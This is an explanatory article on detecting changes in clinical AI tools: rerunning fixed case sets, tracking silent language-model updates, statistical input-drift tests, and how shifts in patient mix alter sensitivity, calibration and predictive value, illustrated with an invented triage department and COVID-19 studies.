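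The set doesn't have to be large. If an update changes the tool's mark for 1% of patients, a random set of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Comparing scores as well as marks will catch smaller changes, because a score can move without crossing the threshold. The department could make the test more sensitive by including more older patients and cases close to the threshold, but the share of changed answers would then no longer match the share among its real patients.

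If the department sends stored inputs straight to the model, the test covers the model and the threshold but not the laboratory feed. To include the feed, the department has to enter the cases into a test copy of the records system, as if the patients had just arrived. It also has to keep the visit date constant. Otherwise, a tool that calculates age from date of birth will add a year to each stored patient's age every year.

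Even a test of the whole feed can't check the machine that took the image. When the UK programme's mammography equipment was upgraded, rerunning the AI on mammograms stored before the upgrade would have given the same results as before. Pathology laboratories can avoid this problem because they keep the glass slides. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* suggests processing some of the same slides on both the old and updated systems and checking that the AI's output stays within limits set in advance. A screening service can't X-ray last year's patients again, so it may do best to upgrade one machine first and watch that machine's recall rate. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* warns that services sometimes can't reverse an upgrade that turns out to harm the AI's performance.

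When a new version of a tool changes its answers, someone has to decide whether the new answers are better. Larsen and colleagues could do this because they knew which women had cancer. Of the 737 cancers found by screening, 58 gained the top score under the new version and 11 lost it. Both radiologists had rated at least three of those 11 as moderately suspicious or worse. Another 200 women had interval cancers, which are diagnosed between scheduled screenings. Of these cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the total with that score fell only from 90 to 89. A hospital that compared only the totals would have missed that nearly a quarter of the interval cancers had gained or lost the top score.

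*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes earlier research on "negative flips", in which a new version of a language model does worse on particular tasks despite being better on average. The case-by-case comparison is therefore still worth doing when the average improves.

### Allowing for random variation in language models

Most conventional models give the same score every time they receive the same input, so even one changed answer is worth investigating. Language models can give different answers to the same question. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests them against current Australian clinical policy, compared two runs of one model under identical conditions. The runs agreed on 276 of 284 answers, or 97.2%. A hospital that ran a similar set of questions once before an update and once after could find eight changed answers even if the update had no effect.

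Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain where the variation comes from. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a number z for every possible next token and usually picks one at random, giving token i the probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. When T is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the token with the highest z. But z can vary slightly between identical requests, because the provider processes each request alongside others and may run it on different hardware. Lowering T therefore reduces the variation in the model's output but may not remove it.

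The remedy is to run each case several times. Suppose a hospital runs every stored case ten times at baseline and ten times this month. If a case was marked urgent in all ten baseline runs but only two of the new ones, the model has almost certainly changed, because chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 cases. A drop from six urgent results to four could easily be due to chance.

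The hospital can test the whole set at once with a permutation test. It calculates the average difference between the baseline and new answers across all cases. Then it randomly shuffles the 20 answers to each case into two groups of ten and recalculates the average difference, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

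The wording of the stored cases must also stay the same. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models' triage advice before and after changes to how a case was presented, using only cases in which most physicians kept the same recommendation. The physicians' performance changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the models did substantially worse. In *AusClinBench*, ten models gave consistent answers to reworded questions between 67% and 93% of the time, though this test had only 15 questions. Tidying up the abbreviations in a stored case could therefore change a model's recommendation, and the change could be mistaken for the effect of a model update.

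### Updates that nobody announces

A hospital may not know that its language model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and that the provider doesn't disclose. A model's name can stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. Anthropic and Google also offer model names that they redirect to newer versions over time.

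All nine providers in the study also offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that always referred to the same version. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety tests. Even with a fixed model and the temperature set to zero, the advice can change if the provider alters the standing instructions, the safety filters or the documents the model searches.

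The company that sells a hospital an assistant may have built it on another company's model, so the product can keep its name and version number while the underlying model changes. A hospital can ask its supplier to record the exact model version with every output and to give notice of changes. It should also check that its contract allows testing, since six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.

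Chauvin and colleagues tried to measure how often such changes happen. They monitored 189 endpoints, the connections through which customers reach a model, every hour for more than four months. Each time they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities above) for the first token of the reply. To compare two periods, they averaged the log probability of each token in each period and took the mean gap between the averages:

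S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and the two ā terms are a token's average log probability in the first and second periods. A large S means the model's output has shifted by more than its usual variation.

The team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, so the 37 changes remain unconfirmed.

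The method costs only about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the medical advice has changed. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on one large gateway returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for ordinary users who can only send requests and read the answers. For now, this kind of test suits suppliers better than hospitals. A supplier could run it every hour and rerun the clinical cases after any alarm.

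### Reading the two checks together

A fixed case set can't show how well the tool works for today's patients. EuroSCORE would have given the same answers every year even as heart surgery improved. In the same way, a triage tool could pass every test on patients from 2025 and still fail on a disease that first appeared in 2026. The set is most useful alongside the recommendation rate:

| | Stored answers unchanged | Stored answers changed |
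|---|---|---|
| **Rate unchanged** | No sign of a change, though the tool may still have become less accurate | The tool, its settings or its feed changed, but the effects are small or cancel out |
| **Rate changed** | The patients probably changed, or something the stored cases bypass, such as a scanner | The tool, its settings or its feed changed, and the patients may have changed too |

If only the rate has changed, the cause may be new equipment or a change in how nurses record symptoms, since neither would affect the stored answers. Staff should check for both before attributing the change to the patients. If the stored answers have changed but the rate has not, someone should still review the cases whose answers changed, because the tool may now be missing different patients.

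### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Input tests compare the data the tool receives now with the data it received at baseline. The simplest test checks for missing values, while others compare whole distributions.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one variable at a time. For each value x, it takes the share of patients at or below x in each period, and then finds the largest gap between the two shares:

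D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Suppose the share of the invented department's patients who are under 65 falls from 80% to 70%. D for age is then at least 0.10. With 10,000 patients in each period, any D above about 0.019 is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 100 patients in each period, D would have to exceed about 0.19 to be significant. A large department could therefore get an alarm for a shift of 2 percentage points, while a small clinic could get none for a shift of 10.

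Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many variables at once. It converts each patient's data into a list of numbers, averages the lists in each period, and measures the distance between the two averages. With a suitable conversion, MMD can detect changes in the variables' averages, in their spread, and in how they combine.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020 in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They applied it to image features combined with the outputs of a model that classified 14 findings. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19, but the model's average AUC hardly changed.

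Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance figures are a poor way to detect data drift. But in their study, a major change in the patients also set off an alarm without any clear loss of performance. The AUC may have missed some harm, because it was an average over 14 findings and software had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports.

Kore and colleagues also tested artificial changes in the mix of patients. With 4,000 images in each period, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase to detect a change in those aged 65 or over. Older people already made up 62% of the patients, which may be part of the reason, but the researchers could not fully explain the difference. The test's weakness with older patients is serious for a department like the invented one, where they account for most of the tool's misses. With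 only 500 images, the test missed a 40% increase in male patients that it detected with 4,000.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, tested whether an alarm means that a model has become less accurate. They applied 30 changes, such as blurring and altered brightness, to chest X-rays and ran the altered images through two public models. A test on the models' internal summary of each image raised an alarm for 97% of the changes, compared with 52% for a test on the outputs. They then altered the internal summaries in six ways that could not affect the outputs. Only the test on the summaries raised an alarm, and it did so all six times.

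The average shift in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much worse the models did on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A test on the internal summaries, however, was best at predicting a fall in AUC. Both models had failed the team's minimum standard for accuracy on these images, so the results are better evidence about the monitors than about the models. The experiment still gives a hospital good reason to look at the outputs before reacting to an input alarm.

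Records of emergency calls show the same problem over a longer period. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) analysed dispatchers' notes on 2,574,230 incidents in the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. They compared months using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The notes changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and data storage system. Models trained only on the earliest notes performed worst in later years.

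The notes shifted again in March 2020, and the team has not established why. Models still predicted life-threatening emergencies better in 2020 than in other years. The team thinks lockdowns made the task easier by reducing the variety of calls. The notes also differed between warm and cold months, so a hospital that compares January with July can expect an alarm every year.

### Faults that input tests miss

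Input tests can't detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, showed how much damage such drift can do. They trained a model on a survey about mental health in the technology industry, not on hospital records, to predict which respondents had sought treatment. They then simulated new respondents who were just as likely to say that their mental health interfered with work, but progressively weakened the link between that answer and having sought treatment.

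The model's precision (positive predictive value) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Neither Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the most important inputs nor a test for unusual combinations of inputs detected a change. A check based on Jensen–Shannon divergence raised some intermittent alarms, but they were unrelated to the size of the change.

The researchers designed the simulation to leave the inputs unchanged, so the input tests failed, as expected. Real changes often affect both the inputs and their meaning, and an input test might then raise an alarm. But the simulation shows that a hospital can't treat a lack of alarms as evidence that its tool is still accurate. The recommendation rate and the fixed case set would not have revealed the problem either, because the model gave the same answers to the same people.

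### Comparing the tool with other models

Another approach is to run several models on the same case and compare their answers. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Stanford that checks software for detecting brain bleeds. Five other models, each with a different design, analyze the same scan. If all five agree with the main tool, the radiologist can be more confident in its answer, and if few agree, the radiologist should look again. Unlike an input test that uses a model's internal features, the system doesn't need access to the inner workings of the commercial product.

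One study tested a monitoring method on nearly 3,000 scans. When the main tool reported a bleed, the accuracy gained from warnings about low agreement outweighed the false alarms. When it reported no bleed, the benefit depended on how common bleeds were, and the false alarms often outweighed the gains if bleeds were rare.

In the invented department, for example, the tool marks 8,382 patients routine, and 66 of them are critically ill. Suppose a group of other models disagreed with the tool on 80% of those 66 patients and on only 5% of the rest. Staff would get 469 warnings a quarter, and about 53 of them, or one in nine, would be right. Checking them all might be worth the work in triage, where a missed patient can die, but a department with fewer critically ill patients would get more false warnings for each correct one.

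A hospital could also track average agreement over time. A fall would suggest that the scans had become harder or that one of the models had changed. Steady agreement would be weaker evidence that the models were still accurate, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. At Stanford, the system tended to fail on scans that radiologists also found difficult, and it performed differently across gender, age and racial groups. It also needs labelled scans for training before a hospital can use it for a new task. As with an AI judge, people still have to check its results against real outcomes.

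### When an input alarm deserves a response

Staff should act on some input alarms before they know whether the recommendations have changed. If the share of patients with no recorded blood pressure rose from 2% to 20%, the hypothetical department should repair the feed at once. The tool might still mark about 16% of patients urgent, but it would lack information it was built to use.

The department should also respond promptly to an alarm if the tool's scores or recommendations have shifted at the same time, or if the change involves patients for whom the tool is known to perform poorly, such as those aged 65 or over. In either case, it should rerun its fixed case set that day and bring forward its next review of outcomes. Kore and colleagues add that a hospital should update its audit sample when its patients change, so that the results reflect the patients it currently treats.

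Many alarms will meet none of these conditions. With 10,000 patients a quarter, the department will often find a difference that is statistically significant but very small. If the scores are steady and the stored answers have not changed, the department need only record the alarm, compare the figures with the same months of the previous year, and check again a month later. The scheduled review of outcomes should go ahead with or without an alarm, because it is the only one of these checks that could have caught the fault in the simulated survey.

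## How a change in patients moves the figures of an unchanged tool

Suppose retirement housing opens near the invented hospital. A year after the baseline, the department again assesses 10,000 patients in a quarter, but 4,000 of them are now 65 or over, up from 2,000. Critically ill patients still make up 2% of those under 65 and 10% of those 65 or over, and the tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in each age group as before.

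Of the 6,000 younger patients, 120 are critically ill. The tool catches 108 of them, misses 12 and raises 588 false alarms. Of the 4,000 older patients, 400 are critically ill, and the tool catches 300, misses 100 and raises 1,080 false alarms.

| | Baseline quarter | Older quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients aged 65 or over | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Critically ill | 360 | 520 |
| Marked urgent | 1,618 (16.2%) | 2,076 (20.8%) |
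| Critically ill, marked routine | 66 | 112 |
| False alarms | 1,324 | 1,668 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 78.5% |
| Specificity | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.2% | 19.7% |

If the department ran its fixed case set, the tool would give every stored patient the same mark as a year ago. But anyone who saw only the totals would probably blame the tool, because it seems to have got worse at recognizing both ill and well patients, and staff have 458 more urgent marks to deal with, or about five more a day.

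Overall sensitivity is an average of the two groups' sensitivities, weighted by how many of the critically ill patients belong to each group:

overall sensitivity = (share of the critically ill who are under 65 × 90%) + (share who are 65 or over × 75%)

At baseline, 56% of the critically ill patients (200 of 360) were 65 or over. In the later quarter, 77% were (400 of 520), which moves overall sensitivity towards the older group's 75%. Specificity is also an average of the two groups' figures, weighted by the number of patients in each who are not critically ill. As long as the two groups' sensitivities stay at 90% and 75%, no mix of ages can bring overall sensitivity below 75%. If the department measured 70% in a large enough sample, something other than the age mix must have changed.

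The unchanged tool misses 46 more critically ill patients than before. About 29 of these misses come from the rise in the number of ill patients, and would have occurred even if overall sensitivity had stayed at 81.7%. The other 17 occur because more of the ill patients are older. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which is about tuberculosis, makes the general point that prevalence (how common a disease is) determines the number of missed cases, whatever the test's sensitivity. Although the department has no fault to repair, 112 critically ill patients are marked as routine, and the tool may no longer be good enough for the patients it now assesses.

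### How a change in patients can hide a fault

Suppose instead that a separate unit for older people opens and takes most of the department's older patients, leaving the department with 9,500 younger patients and 500 older ones. Around the same time, the tool develops a fault that lowers its sensitivity among older patients from 75% to 60%. Its other rates stay the same.

| | Under 65 | 65 or over | All | All, at baseline |
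|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Critically ill | 190 | 50 | 240 | 360 |
| Critically ill, marked routine | 19 | 20 | 39 | 66 |
| False alarms | 931 | 135 | 1,066 | 1,324 |
| Share marked urgent | 11.6% | 33.0% | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 83.8% | 81.7% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% | 89.1% | 86.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

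The tool now misses two in five critically ill older patients, but its overall sensitivity has risen. Specificity has also improved, and the number of missed patients has fallen from 66 to 39. Only the positive predictive value looks worse, and an analyst would probably attribute that to the drop in ill patients. That explanation would be mostly right, because the value would have fallen to 16.4% even without the fault.

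With this mix of ages, a tool without the fault would have had a sensitivity of 86.9%. The department should have compared the 83.8% with that figure rather than with the baseline's 81.7%, and asked why it was 3 points too low.

Sensitivity among older patients is now 60%, below the department's separate limit of 65%. But the new unit has also left the department with only 50 critically ill older patients a quarter, so the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points and may not be convincing on its own. The fixed case set might reveal the fault sooner.

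### Positive predictive value and prevalence

In the older quarter, sensitivity and specificity both fell while positive predictive value rose. The reason is that positive predictive value also depends directly on prevalence. Let p be the share of patients who are critically ill. Out of N patients, Np are ill, and the tool correctly flags Np × sensitivity of them. The other N(1 − p) patients are not ill, and the tool wrongly flags N(1 − p) × (1 − specificity) of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives Bayes' rule:

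positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

At baseline, p is 3.6%, so this is 0.0294 / (0.0294 + 0.1324), or 18.2%.

Textbook examples usually change p and hold sensitivity and specificity constant. In the older quarter, p rises to 5.2%, and that method predicts a positive predictive value of 24.6%, but the department would find 19.7%. The prediction is too high because the extra patients come from the group in which the tool is less accurate. An analyst who adjusted only for prevalence might then report that the tool's flags were less reliable than they should be, although nothing was wrong with the tool.

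The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of illness after a flag equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). This ratio is 9 for the department's younger patients and only 2.5 for its older ones, so an urgent mark is much weaker evidence of critical illness in an older patient. Urgent marks are still right more often for older patients (21.7% against 15.5%), because critical illness is five times as common among them. A high positive predictive value in one group is therefore not evidence that the tool works well there.

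Routine marks have become less reassuring. At baseline, 1 in 127 patients with a routine mark was critically ill, compared with 1 in 71 in the older quarter.

### Predicting an outcome from its causes or its effects

Van Amsterdam offers a way to predict which figures a change in patients should alter. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC measure discrimination, which is how well a tool separates patients with the outcome from those without it. They depend on the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome, written P(X|Y), where X is the inputs and Y the outcome. Calibration depends on the reverse, P(Y|X), which is how often patients with given inputs have the outcome. Van Amsterdam defines a case-mix shift as a change in the distribution of the cause while the process that leads from cause to effect stays the same. Which figures change depends on whether the cause is an input,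 the outcome or something else.

A model might predict a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or similar event from their age and whether they have diabetes, both of which help cause the outcome. If a general practice has 800 patients with a 5% risk and 200 with a 30% risk, and the model gives each patient the correct risk, its AUC is 0.72. Suppose a diabetes clinic then uses the same model on 200 patients with a 5% risk and 800 with a 30% risk. Its predictions are still correct for every patient, and the predicted and actual event rates are both 25%. But its AUC is only 0.61, because many more pairs of patients have the same score and the model can't rank them.

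According to Van Amsterdam's first theorem, a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated if the mix of inputs changes but the risk for each set of inputs does not. This is because calibration error is the average gap between predicted and true risk across all patients, so if the gap is zero for every kind of patient, the average is zero whatever the mix. Real tools often fail to meet the theorem's two conditions. The model must already have been right for every kind of patient, and the new population can't include a kind of patient that was absent from the old one. If a model overestimates risk only in people with diabetes, its average error will rise as their share of patients grows.

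Diagnosis usually works in the other direction, because the disease causes the signs that the tool detects. Suppose a tool for detecting strokes on brain scans flags 90% of patients with a stroke and 10% of those without. At a general hospital where 200 of every 1,000 scanned patients have had a stroke, the tool flags 180 of them and 80 others, so 69% of its flags are right. At a specialist stroke centre where 500 of every 1,000 have had one, it flags 450 of them and 50 others, so 90% are right. Sensitivity and specificity are 90% at both hospitals, but if the tool displays a 69% chance of stroke for each flagged patient, that figure is much too low at the stroke centre.

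This holds at every threshold, by the second theorem. If the outcome becomes more or less common, but the tool's scores are distributed as before among patients with it and among patients without it, then sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same but calibration changes.

Sometimes a third factor causes both the inputs and the outcome. Van Amsterdam's example is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, where smoking causes both. If the number of smokers in a population changes, so does the share of yellow-fingered people who have cancer, and so does the share of people with cancer who have yellow fingers. The tool's calibration and discrimination can therefore both change.

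| What the tool does | What changes in the patients | Calibration | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a later outcome from its causes | How common the causes are | Holds | Usually changes |
| Detects a present disease from its signs | How common the disease is | Changes | Holds |
| Uses inputs that share a cause with the outcome | How common the shared cause is | Can change | Can change |

The invented triage tool belongs in the last row, with age as the shared cause. Older patients are more often critically ill, and the data the tool receives about them differ from younger patients' data, whether they are ill or not. When more older patients arrive, the share of ill patients marked urgent falls from 81.7% to 78.5%, and the share of patients marked urgent who are ill rises from 18.2% to 19.7%. Neither share changes within an age group.

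A tool that took age as an input and estimated each patient's risk correctly would stay calibrated however many older people arrived. The average risk among patients marked urgent could still change, because the mark covers patients with very different risks.

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, call this a confounder shift. They explain that a change in a shared cause alters the inputs, the outcome rate and the relationship between inputs and outcome, even if every underlying process stays the same. The right label for the change depends partly on what the department records about its patients. An analyst without the patients' ages would see that a routine mark now means a higher risk than before and could reasonably call that concept drift, while an analyst with the ages would see an ordinary case-mix shift.

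### How well the theory fits real models

Van Amsterdam first checked the theory with simulated screening, general practice and hospital settings, training a model in each and testing it in all three. The results matched the theorems, but a match was almost certain because the simulation used the same assumptions.

The test on real models used a published review of cardiovascular prediction models. It had the necessary data for 1,170 outside validations of 342 models. For each validation, van Amsterdam calculated how much of the model's advantage over random scores had been gained or lost:

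δ = (AUC in the new data − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

For example, a model whose AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.70 has lost a third of its advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.50). If diagnostic models keep their AUC when the case mix changes, δ should vary less for them than for prognostic models, which predict later events. The variance of δ was 8.2 times as high for the prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

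This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and they covered only 11 models. Those models may have been unusually stable, or they may have been validated on patients much like the original ones. The review also had no figures on calibration, so half of the theory remains untested. The comparison also assumes that every diagnostic model works from effects and every prognostic model from causes, which van Amsterdam accepts may be too crude. Many diagnostic models, for example, use age, which is not an effect of the disease.

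The same difficulty affects triage tools. Age and past illnesses help cause critical illness, while low blood pressure is usually a sign of it. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers could make a model's performance more dependable by using only causes or only effects as inputs. For triage, this would mean giving up either the patient's history or the vital signs, and few departments would accept that.

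The figures for the Australian model that predicts admission from triage data changed by different amounts. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports that, without retraining, the model's sensitivity rose from 57% in its 2016–2017 training data to 66% over the next six years, while its specificity fell from 93% to 91%. Its AUC held up, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from about 1 percentage point in the training data to nearly 5, although the 1-point figure is probably too low.

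Over the six years, patients' average age rose by 1.7 years and the mix of complaints changed a great deal. But admission comes after triage, so if only the model's inputs had changed, calibration should have held. Something else probably changed as well, such as which patients doctors chose to admit. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19.

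The theory is most useful to a hospital for showing which changes need explaining. If a ten-year risk model moves to a clinic with more uniform patients, its AUC is expected to fall, and the first thing to check is whether its predicted risks are still right. Van Amsterdam adds that if a model's AUC and calibration both stay the same at a second hospital, that may be because the two hospitals have similar patients, so it's weak evidence that the model would work for different ones. This caution is sensible, although the figures can also stay the same because the effects of two changes cancel out.

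### Why AUC depends on how varied the patients are

AUC tends to be lower when patients are alike, because it is harder to rank two 85-year-olds with heart failure than to rank one of them above a healthy 30-year-old.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, used simulations to show how misleading this can be. Each simulated patient had one characteristic, x, which averaged zero. The patient's true risk was

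risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−βx))

where β sets how strongly x affects the risk. The researchers fitted a model to one group of patients and tested it on another, repeating this 1,000 times for each scenario.

| | Spread of x (standard deviation) | True β | Median AUC | AUC if the model were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of patients | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Patients more alike, model still correct | 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
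| Patients more varied, model now wrong | 1.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 when the patients were more alike, although the model was still correct. When the patients were more varied and x had a weaker effect on their risk, the AUC stayed at 0.92 although the model was now wrong. The greater spread in x offset its weaker effect, since the product of the two was still 3 (1.5 × 2 instead of 1 × 3).

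The patients in the last scenario would still have been worse off. For someone with x = −1, the model would predict a risk of about 5% when the true risk was 12%. A hospital could have found this problem by checking calibration, but not by monitoring AUC alone.

Nieboer and colleagues examined a statistical test that other researchers had proposed for deciding whether a model is safe to use in a new population. The test, which looks for a change in AUC, raised an alarm more often when the model was correct (18% to 39% of simulations) than when it was wrong (1% to 3%). False alarms became more frequent with larger samples, because these made the harmless fall in AUC easier to detect.

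They found the same pattern with a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, motor response and pupil reactions. They built it using data from one trial, where its AUC was 0.71, and tested it on 14 other datasets, where its AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. In two of these, the AUC was 0.68. A correct model would have reached only 0.69 in the first, so nearly all of the fall came from the patients being more alike, but it would have reached 0.75 in the second. A hospital needs this benchmark, which it can calculate from the model's own predictions, to tell whether a fall in AUC comes from a change in patients or from errors in the model.

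### The spectrum effect

The theorem about diagnosis assumes that the tool's inputs for ill patients are the same wherever it is used, but often they differ. The spectrum effect is the variation in a test's performance between groups of patients, including groups with milder and more severe forms of the same disease.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most diseases are not simply present or absent. Doctors diagnose diabetes when a patient's fasting blood glucose is 7 mmol/L or more. Someone whose true level is 7.1 can easily get a reading of 6.9, but someone whose true level is 12 almost certainly won't. A test's error rate therefore depends on how many patients are close to that cutoff. In a population with little diabetes, a larger share of those who have it are just above 7, so the test misses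 a larger share of them.

In one simulation, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points as the average level of the measured trait changed. Prevalence alone didn't determine these figures. When 20% of the simulated people had the disease, sensitivity was 85% if most people were close to the line between ill and well, but 98% if the ill and the well formed two separate groups.

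This matters to a hospital that takes its baseline from a published study. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the invented example of a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial throat and nose infections. Of the doctor's patients with symptoms of these infections, 10% have one. One study compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found that the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%, so the doctor would expect 78% of positive results to be right. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so the doctor would expect 50% of positive results to be right. The test and the prevalence are the same in both calculations, but the first study left out most of the patients who are hard to classify.

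Usher-Smith and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a test will usually have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is less common. The invented department is an exception. In its older quarter, critical illness became more common, but sensitivity fell because the additional ill patients were harder for the tool to recognize. To predict the direction of a change, a department has to know who the new patients are as well as the prevalence.

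A triage tool might do worse with older people because they tend to have more illnesses at once. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out that a patient's other illnesses can cause both false alarms and missed cases. Age can also matter for much simpler tests. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) studied 1,781 women who had a cervical smear followed by a closer examination, and found that age was one of the factors affecting the smear's sensitivity or specificity.

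Elie and Coste reserve the term "spectrum bias" for differences that also alter the likelihood ratio, and so the chance of disease after a given result. The triage tool meets that definition because its ratio is 9 for younger patients and 2.5 for older ones. If the department used a single average ratio for everyone, it would overestimate the chance of disease in older patients marked urgent and underestimate it in younger ones.

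The spectrum effect can also occur within an age group. Suppose that 80 of the 160 critically ill younger patients at baseline had obvious signs, and the tool caught all of them. It also caught 64 of the 80 with less obvious signs, for the baseline total of 144. Ambulances then start taking 60 of the obvious cases straight to a specialist centre. The department now sees 100 critically ill younger patients, and the tool catches 84 of them. Its sensitivity among younger patients has dropped from 90% to 84%, and its overall sensitivity from 81.7% to 78%, while the mix of ages has barely changed. An analyst who compared the two quarters by age alone would conclude that the tool had a fault. Recording how patients arrived and what they complained of could help the analyst find the real explanation.

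A better diagnostic test can have a similar effect even when the patients stay the same. Butler and colleagues describe the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer medicine, where a more sensitive test moves patients from one stage of disease to another although their health has not changed. If the invented hospital started using a blood test that detected milder heart damage, doctors might count more of its patients as critically ill. Many of the added cases would have few outward signs, so the tool's sensitivity would fall.

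### Two cases from the start of COVID-19

The sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic show how quickly a change in patients can affect an unchanged model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* followed Epic's sepsis model at four health systems, counting no more than one alert per patient per day. For eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of inpatients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10%. It then more than doubled within a month:

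| Week, by days since the first COVID-19 case | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7–13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14–20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21–27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28–34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35–41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

At first, the share rose only because there were fewer patients. In the second week, the hospitals had over 1,200 fewer inpatients than in the first but almost the same number of alerts. The researchers explain that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. From the third week on, the number of alerts rose as well.

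The drop in patient numbers can explain less than half of the rise in the percentage of patients with alerts. Three weeks before the first case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) had an alert each day. If every patient who later disappeared from the count had been one without an alert, those 953 would have been 14% of the later total of 6,634. The actual figure was 21%, so the rest of the rise must reflect new or sicker patients who set off more alerts.

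The researchers did not measure accuracy, but many of the new patients were severely ill, so the alerts may have been right as often as before. The University of Michigan still switched off its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The researchers note that even correct alerts might not have helped much, since hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. A hospital can therefore have a good reason to pause a tool that is working as well as it ever did.

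Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, had the patient outcomes that the sepsis study lacked. They trained a model to predict at triage whether patients at an emergency department in Southampton, England, would need admission, then compared its performance on 37,367 attendances before the pandemic took hold and 4,726 afterwards. In the later period, fewer people walked in, fewer came with wounds and other injuries, and the average patient was older and much more likely to need admission.

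The model's AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, but its average precision, which summarizes positive predictive value across all thresholds, rose. The researchers attribute the rise to the higher admission rate, not to a better model. At a threshold that caught 75% of admissions, a larger share of the patients who went home got a false alarm. This resembles the invented department's older quarter, where specificity falls while positive predictive value rises. A hospital that monitored only precision would have thought the model was improving.

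Duckworth and colleagues could not tell why the AUC had fallen. The department may have been seeing more of the kinds of patients for whom the model's predictions had always been poor, which would be a case-mix shift. Or the pandemic may have changed what happened to similar patients, for example by changing whom doctors admitted, which would be concept drift. The department's procedures were changing in the same weeks, so both could have happened.

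Comparing similar patients before and after would help separate the two explanations, but only if analysts can tell from the records which patients are similar. Butler and colleagues point out that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and that hospitals had recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. An analyst who matched patients by diagnosis would have compared COVID-19 patients to people with ordinary pneumonia, and could have mistaken the difference between the diseases for a fault in the model.

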